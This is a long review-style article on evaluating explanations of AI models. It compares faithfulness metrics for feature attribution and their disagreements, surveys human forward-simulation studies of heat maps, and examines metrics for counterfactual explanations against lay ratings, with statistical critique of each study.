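| Replacement for a and b | Score after replacing a | Score after replacing b | Larger fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3 | 2 | b (3 against 2) |
| Their averages, 0 and 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | a (2 against 0.5) |

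For the same model and input, a deletion test that replaces features with zeros favours an attribution that ranks b first, while one that replaces them with averages favours an attribution that ranks a first.

Both replacements can be reasonable. Replacing b with zero shows how much its whole value adds to the score, while replacing it with the average shows how much its difference from the average adds, which is very little because 3 is close to 2.5. Zero is a natural replacement for a word count, where it means that the word is absent, but an odd one for a person's age. Black pixels aren't neutral either, because blackening the dog changes very little if it is already black.

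Tomsett and colleagues found the same effect in a trained image classifier. When they replaced pixels with the dataset's average, starting with the most relevant, the best method was gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. When they used random colours instead, the best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

The LessWrong forum post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which similar removal experiments often vary when they test circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. A commenter pointed out that even an average is underspecified until someone names the data to average over. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that researchers can adjust settings like these until an evaluation gives the outcome they want.

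### Unnatural inputs and redundant features

A photograph with hundreds of black pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Manna and Sett (2024) point out in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* that deletion, insertion and several other popular tests never check for this.

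A metric called ROAD tries to reduce the problem by filling in each removed pixel from its neighbours and adding some noise. This can change a ranking a lot. When Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ranked 17 attribution methods on images in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, DeepLIFT came second on deletion and 14th on ROAD. But ROAD's results also depend on the amount of noise. Klein and colleagues had to tune it carefully, because with the wrong amount the model's recorded results were all 0 or all 1.

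Removal can also leave information behind. As Tomsett and colleagues explain, setting the pixels along an edge to the average colour only changes the edge's contrast, without removing the edge.

Redundant features cause a different sort of conflict, which occurs even if removal works perfectly. Imagine a dog detector that adds 10 to its score if it can see at least one ear and 3 if it can see a collar. Two attributions both put the left ear first but disagree about what comes next:

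| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear, right ear, collar | 13, 13, 3, 0 | 7.25 | 0, 10, 10, 13 | 8.25 |
| Left ear, collar, right ear | 13, 13, 10, 0 | 9 | 0, 10, 13, 13 | 9 |

The first attribution is better on deletion, because the score drops sharply only when both ears are gone. The second is better on insertion, because the right ear adds nothing once the left one is visible. In a test that removes one feature at a time, neither ear would appear to matter.

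A method can also rank higher on a metric that works in a similar way. Occlusion, an attribution method, covers one region of an image at a time and scores the region by how far the output falls. The region perturbation metric also replaces whole regions, starting with the most important. In the image rankings of Klein and colleagues, occlusion came third of 17 on region perturbation. It came 12th on insertion, 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, three metrics that change the image in much smaller steps.

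Manna and Sett raise the same concern about LIME, because it alters inputs much as the metrics that remove features in order do. This resemblance does not guarantee a good result, since LIME came last of the 17 methods on deletion, insertion and pixel flipping.

### Four comparisons of faithfulness metrics

Besides Tomsett and colleagues and Klein and colleagues, two other groups compared faithfulness metrics on a larger scale. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that applies the same metrics to image and text models. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) studied tabular data, such as loan records. In the table below, a positive correlation always means agreement. Some published signs are reversed because a low value is good on some metrics and bad on others.

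| Study | Attribution methods | Faithfulness metrics | Datasets | Correlation between metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | 4, plus an edge detector | 3 | 1 (small photographs) | −0.77 to 0.34 |
| Li and colleagues | At least 6 | 5 | 2 (photographs, film reviews) | −0.17 to 0.59 |
| Barr and colleagues | 3, each with 4 baselines, plus random scores | 3 | 5 (tabular) | Poor overall |
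| Klein and colleagues | 17 | 11 | 9 (images, 3D scans, point clouds) | Positive among pixel-removal metrics, negative between these and ROAD |

The two ranges are not directly comparable. Tomsett and colleagues tested, for one attribution method at a time, whether two metrics rated the same images highly. Li and colleagues correlated average scores across combinations of model and method.

#### An edge detector beats real explanations

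Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, and scored heat maps for all 10,000 test images. They included an edge detector as a baseline. Its maps look like plausible explanations, but it doesn't use the model, so they could be faithful only by accident.

Removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave opposite rankings of the methods. In the second test, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. Tomsett and colleagues think they did well because both give low scores to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing those blocks with the average colour removes little that the model needs.

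SHAP and gradient × input did worse than a random order in that test. Both give negative scores to pixels they treat as evidence against the label, and the test removes those pixels first. The network was over 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the label could hardly raise its confidence further. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat the random order.

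The correlation of −0.77 is between SHAP's results on these two tests. The images where its heat maps did well on one test tended to be those where they did badly on the other. This probably has more to do with the images than with SHAP. For some images, the classifier's label changes easily whichever pixels are removed, which improves the result when the most relevant pixels are removed first and worsens it when the least relevant are removed first.

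Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a metric ranked the attribution methods in the same order from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, was at most 0.48, and at most 0.37 without the edge detector, below the 0.65 they cite as a common minimum for reliability. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of their reliability tests, explains that a metric must be reliable to be valid, although reliability does not guarantee that it measures the right thing.

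The average rankings can still be useful despite these low values, because averages over 10,000 images were very precise. But someone deciding which heat map to believe for a single image can't rely on them, since the method with the best average may well not be the best for that image. Tomsett and colleagues also stress that they tested only one model, and that their results show what can go wrong rather than what always does.

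#### Stronger agreement than the signs suggest

Li and colleagues evaluated feature attribution methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a set of film reviews. Their metrics included infidelity, a test that removes the most relevant features first, and the gap between that test's results and those from removing the least relevant features first. They also computed a consensus score by averaging a method's attributions over several models and measuring how close the attribution for one model came to that average. Finally, they painted patches on images, reversed those images' labels, trained models on them, and checked whether the attributions highlighted the patches.

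On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, three of these metrics each ranked a different method first:

| Method | Most relevant first (higher is better) | Gap (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 |
| Random pixel scores | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 |

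All three metrics rank every real method above random scores, although Grad-CAM is only slightly ahead on the first. The metrics differ on which real method is best, and some of the gaps between methods are small.

Li and colleagues report that the most negative correlation in their study is −0.59, between infidelity and the consensus score. Because lower infidelity is better, this is the strongest agreement they found. The next strongest is 0.58, between the consensus score and the gap. The p-value they give for 0.58 implies about 35 combinations of model and method, too few to distinguish a correlation weaker than about 0.33 from zero. Six of the ten correlations are weaker than that. The study therefore gives good evidence that some of the metrics agree, but little evidence that any conflict.

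The agreement with the consensus score also calls for some caution, because an edge detector would get a perfect score by drawing the same map for every model.

#### The same top three on every tabular dataset

Barr and colleagues combined three attribution methods with four baselines, the reference values against which a method measures each feature's contribution. They compared the explanations on three metrics. Ablation alters features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The prediction gap alters only the top few features and measures how much the output changes. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of the others, without running the model on altered inputs.

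Barr and colleagues conclude that the metrics show little consensus and leave users without a way to choose. But in their list of the best explanations, ablation and the prediction gap rank the same three highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. With 12 combinations of method and baseline, there are 1,320 possible ordered top threes, so this agreement is very unlikely to be luck. Bottleneck distance is the exception, and Barr and colleagues admit that it contains no notion of faithfulness. It ranks highest whichever candidate most resembles the others, so if most of them are bad, its top choice will probably be bad too.

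Ablation and the prediction gap ordered the lower-ranked methods differently, and the prediction gap's results depended on its settings. As Barr and colleagues altered more of the 57 features in a spam dataset, the best baseline changed after 11 features and again after 41. When they altered features by adding random noise, random scores ranked above one of the real explanations. They also made explanations steadily worse by shuffling a growing share of them among the inputs. Only the ablation score worsened at every step, as it should have.

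#### Seventeen methods and eleven metrics

LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, is by far the largest of the four. Besides its 11 faithfulness metrics, it includes nine that measure the stability and simplicity of explanations, and it covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. Klein and colleagues built it partly because 18 earlier studies had used few metrics and reached contradictory conclusions about methods such as Grad-CAM.

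On 3D medical scans, the standard deviation of a method's rank across the faithfulness metrics averaged 3.1 and 3.4 places for two models tested with 14 methods, and 3.6 places for a third tested with all 17. Random ranks would give about 4.0 places for 14 methods and 4.9 for 17, so the metrics agreed only a little more than chance would predict.

The amount of agreement also depended on the attribution method. Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks on images varied significantly less than random ranks, counting all 20 metrics. They did in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% for occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods. The ranks in the other 73% weren't necessarily random, since a test on 11 ranks or fewer will often miss real agreement.

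Metrics agree more easily about the best and worst methods. Kernel SHAP came 13th or lower on nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics for images, and Expected Gradients came in the top four on six. LRP attention, which filters a network's attention weights by their relevance to the output, had no stable rank. It came first on pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD, but 16th or 17th on three other metrics.

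The rankings also depended heavily on the type of data. LIME was close to last on images but had the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds, which represent an object by about a thousand points in space. Within one type of data, rankings were mostly similar across datasets and models. A benchmark on photographs is therefore some help in choosing a method for other photographs, but a benchmark on point clouds is a poor guide.

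#### More recent results

Faithfulness metrics also disagree on free-text explanations from language models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such metrics to explanations of common-sense answers from four models. Each metric rated each explanation as a pass or a fail. The two ratings differed in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for the larger of two Llama models.

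*Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 workshop paper by Somani and Prasad, compared nine methods by how well their heat maps matched the outlines of objects. On one set of photographs, occlusion ranked first on a measure they call effectiveness but seventh by overlap with the object. Neither score measures faithfulness, because a classifier may recognise an aeroplane from its wings alone, and a faithful heat map would then leave out most of the plane.

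### Different properties or faulty measurement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should expect faithfulness metrics to differ. An explanation can imply several claims about a model, and the general requirement of faithfulness does not specify which one to test. They divide each metric into three parts to show where these choices are made. If two metrics test different claims, a low correlation between them does not indicate that either has failed.

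This explains much of the disagreement. In the dog detector, deletion and insertion give different results because they treat redundant ears differently. Replacing features with zeros measures their contribution from a different baseline than replacing them with averages. Barr and colleagues' bottleneck distance measures resemblance to other explanations, so it need not agree with ablation. One of the metrics on which LRP attention did worst tests whether images with similar heat maps get the same label, not how the output changes when pixels are removed.

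The reply works less well when two metrics have the same aim and differ only in how they carry it out. Tomsett and colleagues erased pixels with either average or random colours, and the choice changed which method ranked first. Region perturbation and IROF both remove regions in order of importance and record the model's output. They differ in the shape and number of the regions and in what replaces them, yet LRP attention ranked first on one metric and 16th on the other. It is hard to name two properties of an explanation that would account for that gap.

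ROAD also correlates negatively with the other pixel-removal metrics, which is a problem for the reply because ROAD is meant to correct the unnatural images those metrics produce. Many published deletion results are doubtful if the correction works, and the ROAD results are doubtful if it doesn't.

Other results are errors under any definition of faithfulness, such as when a metric ranks an edge detector that ignores the model above methods that examine it, or random scores above a real attribution. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish the choice of what to measure from errors in measuring it, so their argument doesn't justify these results.

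*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares faithfulness metrics by their diagnosticity. Unlike a correlation between two metrics, diagnosticity can show which of them is faulty, or whether both are.

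## Whether more faithful explanations help people predict the model

Studies of heat maps seem to conflict on whether more faithful explanations help people. When people used heat maps from different attribution methods, their performance was only weakly related to the methods' scores on proxy metrics. But when an experiment varied only the faithfulness of the heat maps, people predicted the model much better with the most faithful ones.

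### How a forward simulation experiment works

A forward simulation experiment usually has two phases. In training, participants see inputs with the model's outputs and some explanations. In the test, they predict the model's outputs for new inputs, and their accuracy is the share they predict correctly.

People can often predict an accurate image classifier's output without any explanation, by naming the object in the picture. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) prevented this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by choosing images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A participant who just named the animal would then predict its output correctly 50% of the time, no better than by guessing.

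An explanation can also reveal the model's output directly. If a heat map were red for every wolf and blue for every husky, people could predict the classifier's output perfectly without learning how it works. Colin and colleagues therefore showed participants explanations only during training, not during the test.

Baer and colleagues regard helping people predict a model as a minimal requirement for explanations. If explanations can't do this in a simple, controlled task, they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

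### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. They ran three experiments, each with eight groups of about 30. One group saw no explanations, and another saw control maps, which highlight the eye-catching parts of an image without using the model. The other six each saw heat maps from one attribution method. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then predicted the model's output for seven new ones.

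The usefulness score divides a group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations, so anything above 1 is an improvement:

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
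| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM's heat maps raised people's average accuracy in predicting its output from about 62% to 82%. On the leaves, three methods gave a significant but smaller improvement. No method helped with the foxes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) had similarly found that heat maps taught people about some features a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new images.

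Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion test. They found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. The methods that were least useful on the huskies and the leaves were among the best on the deletion test. They warn that focusing too much on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful.

That warning is stronger than the data support. Each experiment compared only six methods, and with six items a correlation must be stronger than about 0.8 to rule out chance. The study shows that deletion was a poor predictor of which of these six methods would help, but it can't establish that faithfulness does harm.

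Their explanation for the foxes is more convincing. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both species, a viewer still doesn't know whether the model relied on their shape, size or colour. Colin and colleagues compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using an automatic measure of visual similarity, and found that heat maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. Even a perfectly faithful heat map might not help when the regions are this similar.

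### Judging whether the classifier is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people an image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked them to decide whether the label was correct. Because participants already knew the classifier's output, this was not forward simulation.

On photographs of many kinds of objects, people who saw only the confidence score were right 72.4% of the time. Accuracy was 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with three similar images from the training data. On dog breeds, one attribution method lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, likewise found that other types of explanation usually beat heat maps.

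Nguyen and colleagues also correlated people's accuracy on each image with three proxy metrics. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on the varied photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. These metrics measure how well a heat map overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object, rather than faithfulness. The calculation also used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". It therefore tested whether a heat map centred on the object made people more willing to accept a correct label, which they could often do just by looking at the photograph.

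### Three methods and three kinds of evaluation

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three saliency-map methods using self-reports, task performance and metrics. The 166 participants, graduates in information or communication technology, each saw heat maps from one method. For each of 12 image classes, they looked at three examples, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and judged which of six more images it would label correctly.

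| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Images misjudged | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |

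Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM was best on both tasks, although its lead over guided backpropagation in judging single images could be due to chance. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, which also covered stability, complexity and overlap with the object.

Whether the tasks and metrics conflict depends on which faithfulness metric is used. Guided backpropagation scores best on deletion and monotonicity (the correlation between the heat map's values and the model's score as pixels are restored), but Grad-CAM scores best on insertion. A study that used only insertion would have reported that Grad-CAM did best on both the metric and the tasks.

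Kares and colleagues also tested whether people's estimates were more accurate for classes where a method's heat maps scored better. Better deletion scores went with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with less accurate estimates for LIME. These results are shaky because there were only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, some of which may be easier to judge.

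One of their stranger findings, that people did worse with concise heat maps from two of the methods, may come from reading the sparseness metric backwards. They treat low sparseness as a sign of a concise map, but sparseness and their other complexity metric rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. If high sparseness means a concise map, as the name suggests, the two metrics agree and people did better with concise maps.

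### Why the look of a heat map matters

Attribution methods differ in more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches of colour, LIME highlights whole sections of the image, and guided backpropagation seems to trace edges. If people predict the model better with Grad-CAM, it could be because patches are easier to read.

Colin and colleagues found that plain gradients tied for the worst usefulness score on the huskies and for the best on the leaves. They suggest that gradients break a large important area, such as a snowy background, into scattered dots, which matters less when the model relies on fine details such as leaf veins.

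Differences in appearance can reverse the correlation between the faithfulness of heat maps and how accurately people predict the model. Suppose that every 10 points of faithfulness raise people's accuracy by 3 points, and that speckled maps lower it by 10 points compared with smooth ones. If a method with speckled maps is 20 points more faithful than one with smooth maps, people will be 4 points less accurate with it, even though faithfulness helps. To measure the effect of faithfulness, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the maps' appearance the same.

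### Heat maps with a known error

Baer and colleagues did this with 200 participants and an artificial task. Three earlier experiments they cite also controlled whether explanations were correct. But those experiments compared only correct explanations with incorrect ones, and they measured the decisions people made with an AI's help rather than their predictions of the AI.

Each participant saw curves of 200 points and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one Class A or Class B. Each curve consisted of random ups and downs plus a peak or valley, 30 points long, added in a random place. An added peak meant Class A and an added valley meant Class B. Since the random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, people needed the heat map to find the added one. The heat map showed where it was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it could stay on screen during the test without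 revealing the answer.

Four groups saw heat maps that overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Baer and colleagues lowered the overlap by moving the highlighted region sideways, without changing its colours or smoothness. Participants had 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard deviations and group sizes.

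| Overlap | Participants | Mean test accuracy | 95% interval | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 62.3% to 75.7% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 57.5% to 67.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 50.7% to 58.1% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 48.9% to 56.1% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than at full overlap, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Both differences were significant. At 85% overlap, accuracy was 6.6 points lower, with an interval ranging from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point rise. This comparison is inconclusive because the interval includes both no effect and a large one.

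Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points, which would be two extra errors in 20 trials. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heat map make little difference.

A simpler reading is that accuracy could hardly fall further, because it was already at 54.4% and guessing gives 50%. A 10-point drop would have put people well below chance. Accuracy fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points in the two earlier steps, which fits a steady decline that stops when people are guessing. The data are consistent with both this reading and a threshold.

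The experiment also had no group without heat maps, so it doesn't show whether a heat map with 70% overlap is better or worse than none. Colin and colleagues concluded from their control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but those maps scored 0.95 and 0.94, only slightly below 1, and they scored 1.02 on the leaves.

### Good predictions and wrong descriptions

The average of 69% with fully faithful heat maps combines two groups. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test trials correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful heat maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

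After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who saw fully faithful heat maps and predicted the AI well, 12 correctly named the peaks and valleys. The other 11 did not identify the pattern; nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern.

They may have learned to associate the shape under the highlight with a class without thinking of it as a peak or a valley. Or they may have understood the rule but explained it badly, since abstract curves are hard to describe in a sentence or two. Two coders who classified the answers independently agreed on 86.5% of them, so some of the mismatch could come from the coding.

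The reverse also happened at 85% overlap, where 17 people named the right feature but only eight of them reached 80% accuracy. Knowing that peaks matter is not enough if the heat map partly misses the peak, though people who briefly mentioned "peaks" may not have fully understood the feature either. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heat map, not the curve beneath it. They may have struggled to read a heat map at all.

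Forward simulation measures only how well people can predict a model's outputs. That may be enough for someone who needs to anticipate the next output. An auditor who has to report what the model relies on must be able to name the rule it uses, and a good prediction score does not guarantee that.

### When people's own ratings were informative

Participants also rated whether they felt they understood how the AI worked. With fully faithful heat maps, 59% said they did. At 55% overlap, where people were close to guessing, 37% still said they did.

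The correlation between the ratings and accuracy was 0.28 to 0.43 when the overlap was 100%, and mostly near zero otherwise. Within the 100% group, the correlation came mainly from people who predicted well. Baer and colleagues treat this as exploratory, and the groups are small enough that a correlation below about 0.28 could be due to chance.

The near-zero correlations at 70% and 55% are weak evidence about people's self-knowledge, because people in those groups hardly differed in skill. Their accuracy had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5 points, and guessing on all 20 trials would have produced about 11. The 85% group provides better evidence, because its members did differ in skill and most of their ratings still failed to reflect it.

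An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heat maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier, in a setting where the researchers approximately knew the answer. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

### What a better metric score is worth to users

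A better metric score helps users only if the metric measures faithfulness and faithfulness helps people. Comparisons of whole attribution methods test both conditions at once, so a weak correlation could mean that the metric doesn't measure faithfulness, that faithfulness doesn't help people, or that the heat maps' appearance hid the effect. Baer and colleagues tested only the second condition and found that large differences in faithfulness matter. The weak correlations in the other studies are therefore poor evidence that faithfulness is useless to people.

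A developer who raises a faithfulness score slightly can't tell from this evidence whether users will notice, because the result at 85% was inconclusive. There is also no way to convert faithfulness scores into points of overlap. In the study by Kares and colleagues, guided backpropagation scored 0.069 on deletion and Grad-CAM scored 0.127, and nobody knows whether that gap is closer to one point of overlap or to 30.

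Errors in real heat maps may also have different effects. Baer and colleagues moved a single region sideways, whereas an attribution method might scatter its errors across the input or miss one of several important features. Their AI always followed the true rule, so a faithful heat map highlighted what mattered to both the AI and the task. People might dismiss a faithful heat map of a model that relies on the wrong features, like the bird classifier.

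Most importantly, Baer and colleagues set the faithfulness of their heat maps by design instead of estimating it with a metric. A deletion test requires running a trained model on altered curves, but they had no trained model, because they fixed the AI's answer to each curve when they generated the curve. People did better with 100% overlap than with 70%, but the study doesn't show whether a deletion test would have ranked those two sets of heat maps in the right order.

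## Counterfactual explanations rated by lay people

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a heat map, because anyone can run the model on the changed input and see whether the decision changes. But many changes may flip the same decision. Researchers choose among them with proxy metrics that mostly favour small or realistic changes, because they assume people prefer such explanations.

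Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested this assumption, partly because the M4 benchmark had found conflicts between faithfulness metrics. They compared seven metrics with ratings from members of the public and found mostly weak correlations that varied between datasets.

### Seven metrics for a changed input

Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual and $d$ the number of features. The two simplest metrics are:

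$$\text{sparsity}(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}(x_i \neq x'_i)$$

$$\text{proximity}(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - x'_i|$$

Sparsity counts the changed features, and proximity adds up the sizes of the changes. If $x$ is (0.2, −0.5, 1) and $x'$ is (0.6, −0.5, 0), sparsity is 2 and proximity is 0.4 + 0 + 1 = 1.4. Lower is better for both. Confusingly, a counterfactual with few changes has low sparsity.

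The other five metrics use the training data or a model:

| Metric | What it measures | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training examples | Lower |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another | Higher |
| Oracle score | The model's probability for the new class, multiplied by a second model's | Higher |
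| Trust score | Distance to the nearest training examples of any other class, divided by distance to those of the new class | Higher |
| Completeness | Share of the top five features' importance, according to SHAP, that belongs to changed features | Higher |

Despite its name, the trust score does not involve anyone's trust.

Some of these metrics nearly duplicate each other. The study's mushroom dataset has only categorical features, such as odour, which Liedeker and colleagues converted into columns of 0s and 1s. Swapping one odour for another changes two columns by 1 each. If they computed proximity on those columns, it is always twice the sparsity. Other metrics conflict by definition. Changing an extra feature makes sparsity worse but can only raise completeness or leave it the same.

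### 85 counterfactuals and 2,004 sets of ratings

Liedeker and colleagues trained classifiers on three public datasets to predict whether a mushroom is edible, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They generated the counterfactuals with one method, which looks for a changed input close to both the original and typical examples of the new class. It failed on at least half of the test inputs in every dataset. Of the counterfactuals it found, they took 30 each for mushrooms and obesity and all 25 for heart disease.

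Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals, which gave 2,004 sets of ratings, or about 24 per counterfactual. Participants saw a short description and a table of the original and changed inputs, with the changes highlighted. They answered five questions about whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

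Answers to the five questions tended to rise and fall together, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one score. Averaging is statistically reasonable, but the question about accuracy concerns the model's prediction rather than the explanation. A fifth of the score therefore depends on whether people believed the prediction, and few of them can have known whether a mushroom with 22 listed attributes was edible.

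### Results that depend on the direction of the scale

The rating scale ran from 1 (Definitely Yes) to 4 (Definitely No), so a low number was favourable. Yet Liedeker and colleagues interpret the correlations as if a high number were favourable, and their paper does not mention reversing the scale. This matters for every correlation they report:

| Data | Metrics with notable correlations | Correlation | If high ratings are good, people preferred | If low ratings are good, people preferred |
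|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 | Fewer and smaller changes | More and larger changes |
| Obesity levels | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 | Higher values of these metrics | Lower values of these metrics |
| Heart disease | None | Not significant | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| All 85 | Trust score | 0.307 | Higher trust scores | Lower trust scores |

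The published averages appear to be on the original scale, where lower is better. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which makes it the best-rated quality on that scale but would make it the worst on a reversed one. The best rating is believable for a short table with highlighted changes. On mushrooms, the number of changes also correlated negatively with the rating for sufficient detail. This fits the original scale too, since people would naturally find more detail in an explanation with more changes. However, Liedeker and colleagues may have reversed the ratings only when they calculated the correlations.

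If they did, most of the notable correlations are in the direction the metrics' designers would want. A sparsity correlation of around −0.5, for example, would mean that people liked counterfactuals with few changes. If they didn't, the metrics tended to favour the explanations people liked less. Until someone checks the original data, the study can't show which is true.

Diversity correlated negatively with ratings on mushrooms and positively on obesity levels. Reversing the scale would flip both signs, so the correlations would still be opposite. A gap that large between two samples of 30 would rarely arise by chance. Pooled results can mislead because opposite correlations in two datasets can cancel out. Apart from the trust score, every metric had a pooled correlation between −0.1 and 0.1.

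The trust score's correlation with the ratings is modest, at 0.307 with a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.49, and accounts for only 9% of the variation in ratings. The paper describes its correlations as rank-based in one place and as Pearson correlations, which use the actual values, in another. The difference could matter because the trust score is a ratio that becomes very large when a counterfactual almost coincides with training examples, and a few such values can dominate a Pearson correlation.

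### All 127 combinations of metrics

Several weak metrics might still predict ratings well together. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 (2⁷ − 1) non-empty combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of prediction model. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four-fifths of the explanations, predicting the ratings of the rest, and repeating this until every explanation has been in the test set.

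They measured success with R-squared, where $y_i$ is the actual rating, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average rating:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R-squared is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always guesses the average. Suppose three explanations have ratings of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Guessing the average, 2.0, gives squared errors that add up to 0.08. A model that predicts 2.1, 2.1 and 2.0 has squared errors that add up to 0.14, so its R-squared is 1 − 0.14/0.08 = −0.75. A negative value means the model did worse than ignoring the metrics and guessing the average.

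Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best overall. Their average R-squared was −0.47, compared with −1.25 for linear regression. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, random forests had a positive R-squared with 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics. The best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, but that score is likely to be partly luck because it is the highest of 127. Using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse.

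These results are weaker evidence against the metrics than they appear, because a model with too little training data can fail even when its inputs are informative. For heart disease, each model learned from only 20 explanations. By a rough calculation, a linear regression on seven metrics that truly explained 30% of the variation in ratings would still do worse than predicting the average rating every time if it were trained on 20 examples. Overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data, would also produce the decline in performance as metrics are added, even if the extra metrics were informative.

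### Small samples and noisy ratings

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real effect. Liedeker and colleagues report 80% power within each dataset for correlations of 0.50 or more. For a true correlation of 0.30, power with 30 explanations is only about 36%. A correlation from 30 explanations has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, which is probably why the smallest notable correlations are 0.37 and 0.38. Correlations that exceed this threshold also tend to overstate the true value.

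Disagreement between raters makes detection harder still. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between explanations rather than noise, and unreliable ratings shrink a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the ratings} \times \text{reliability of the metric}}$$

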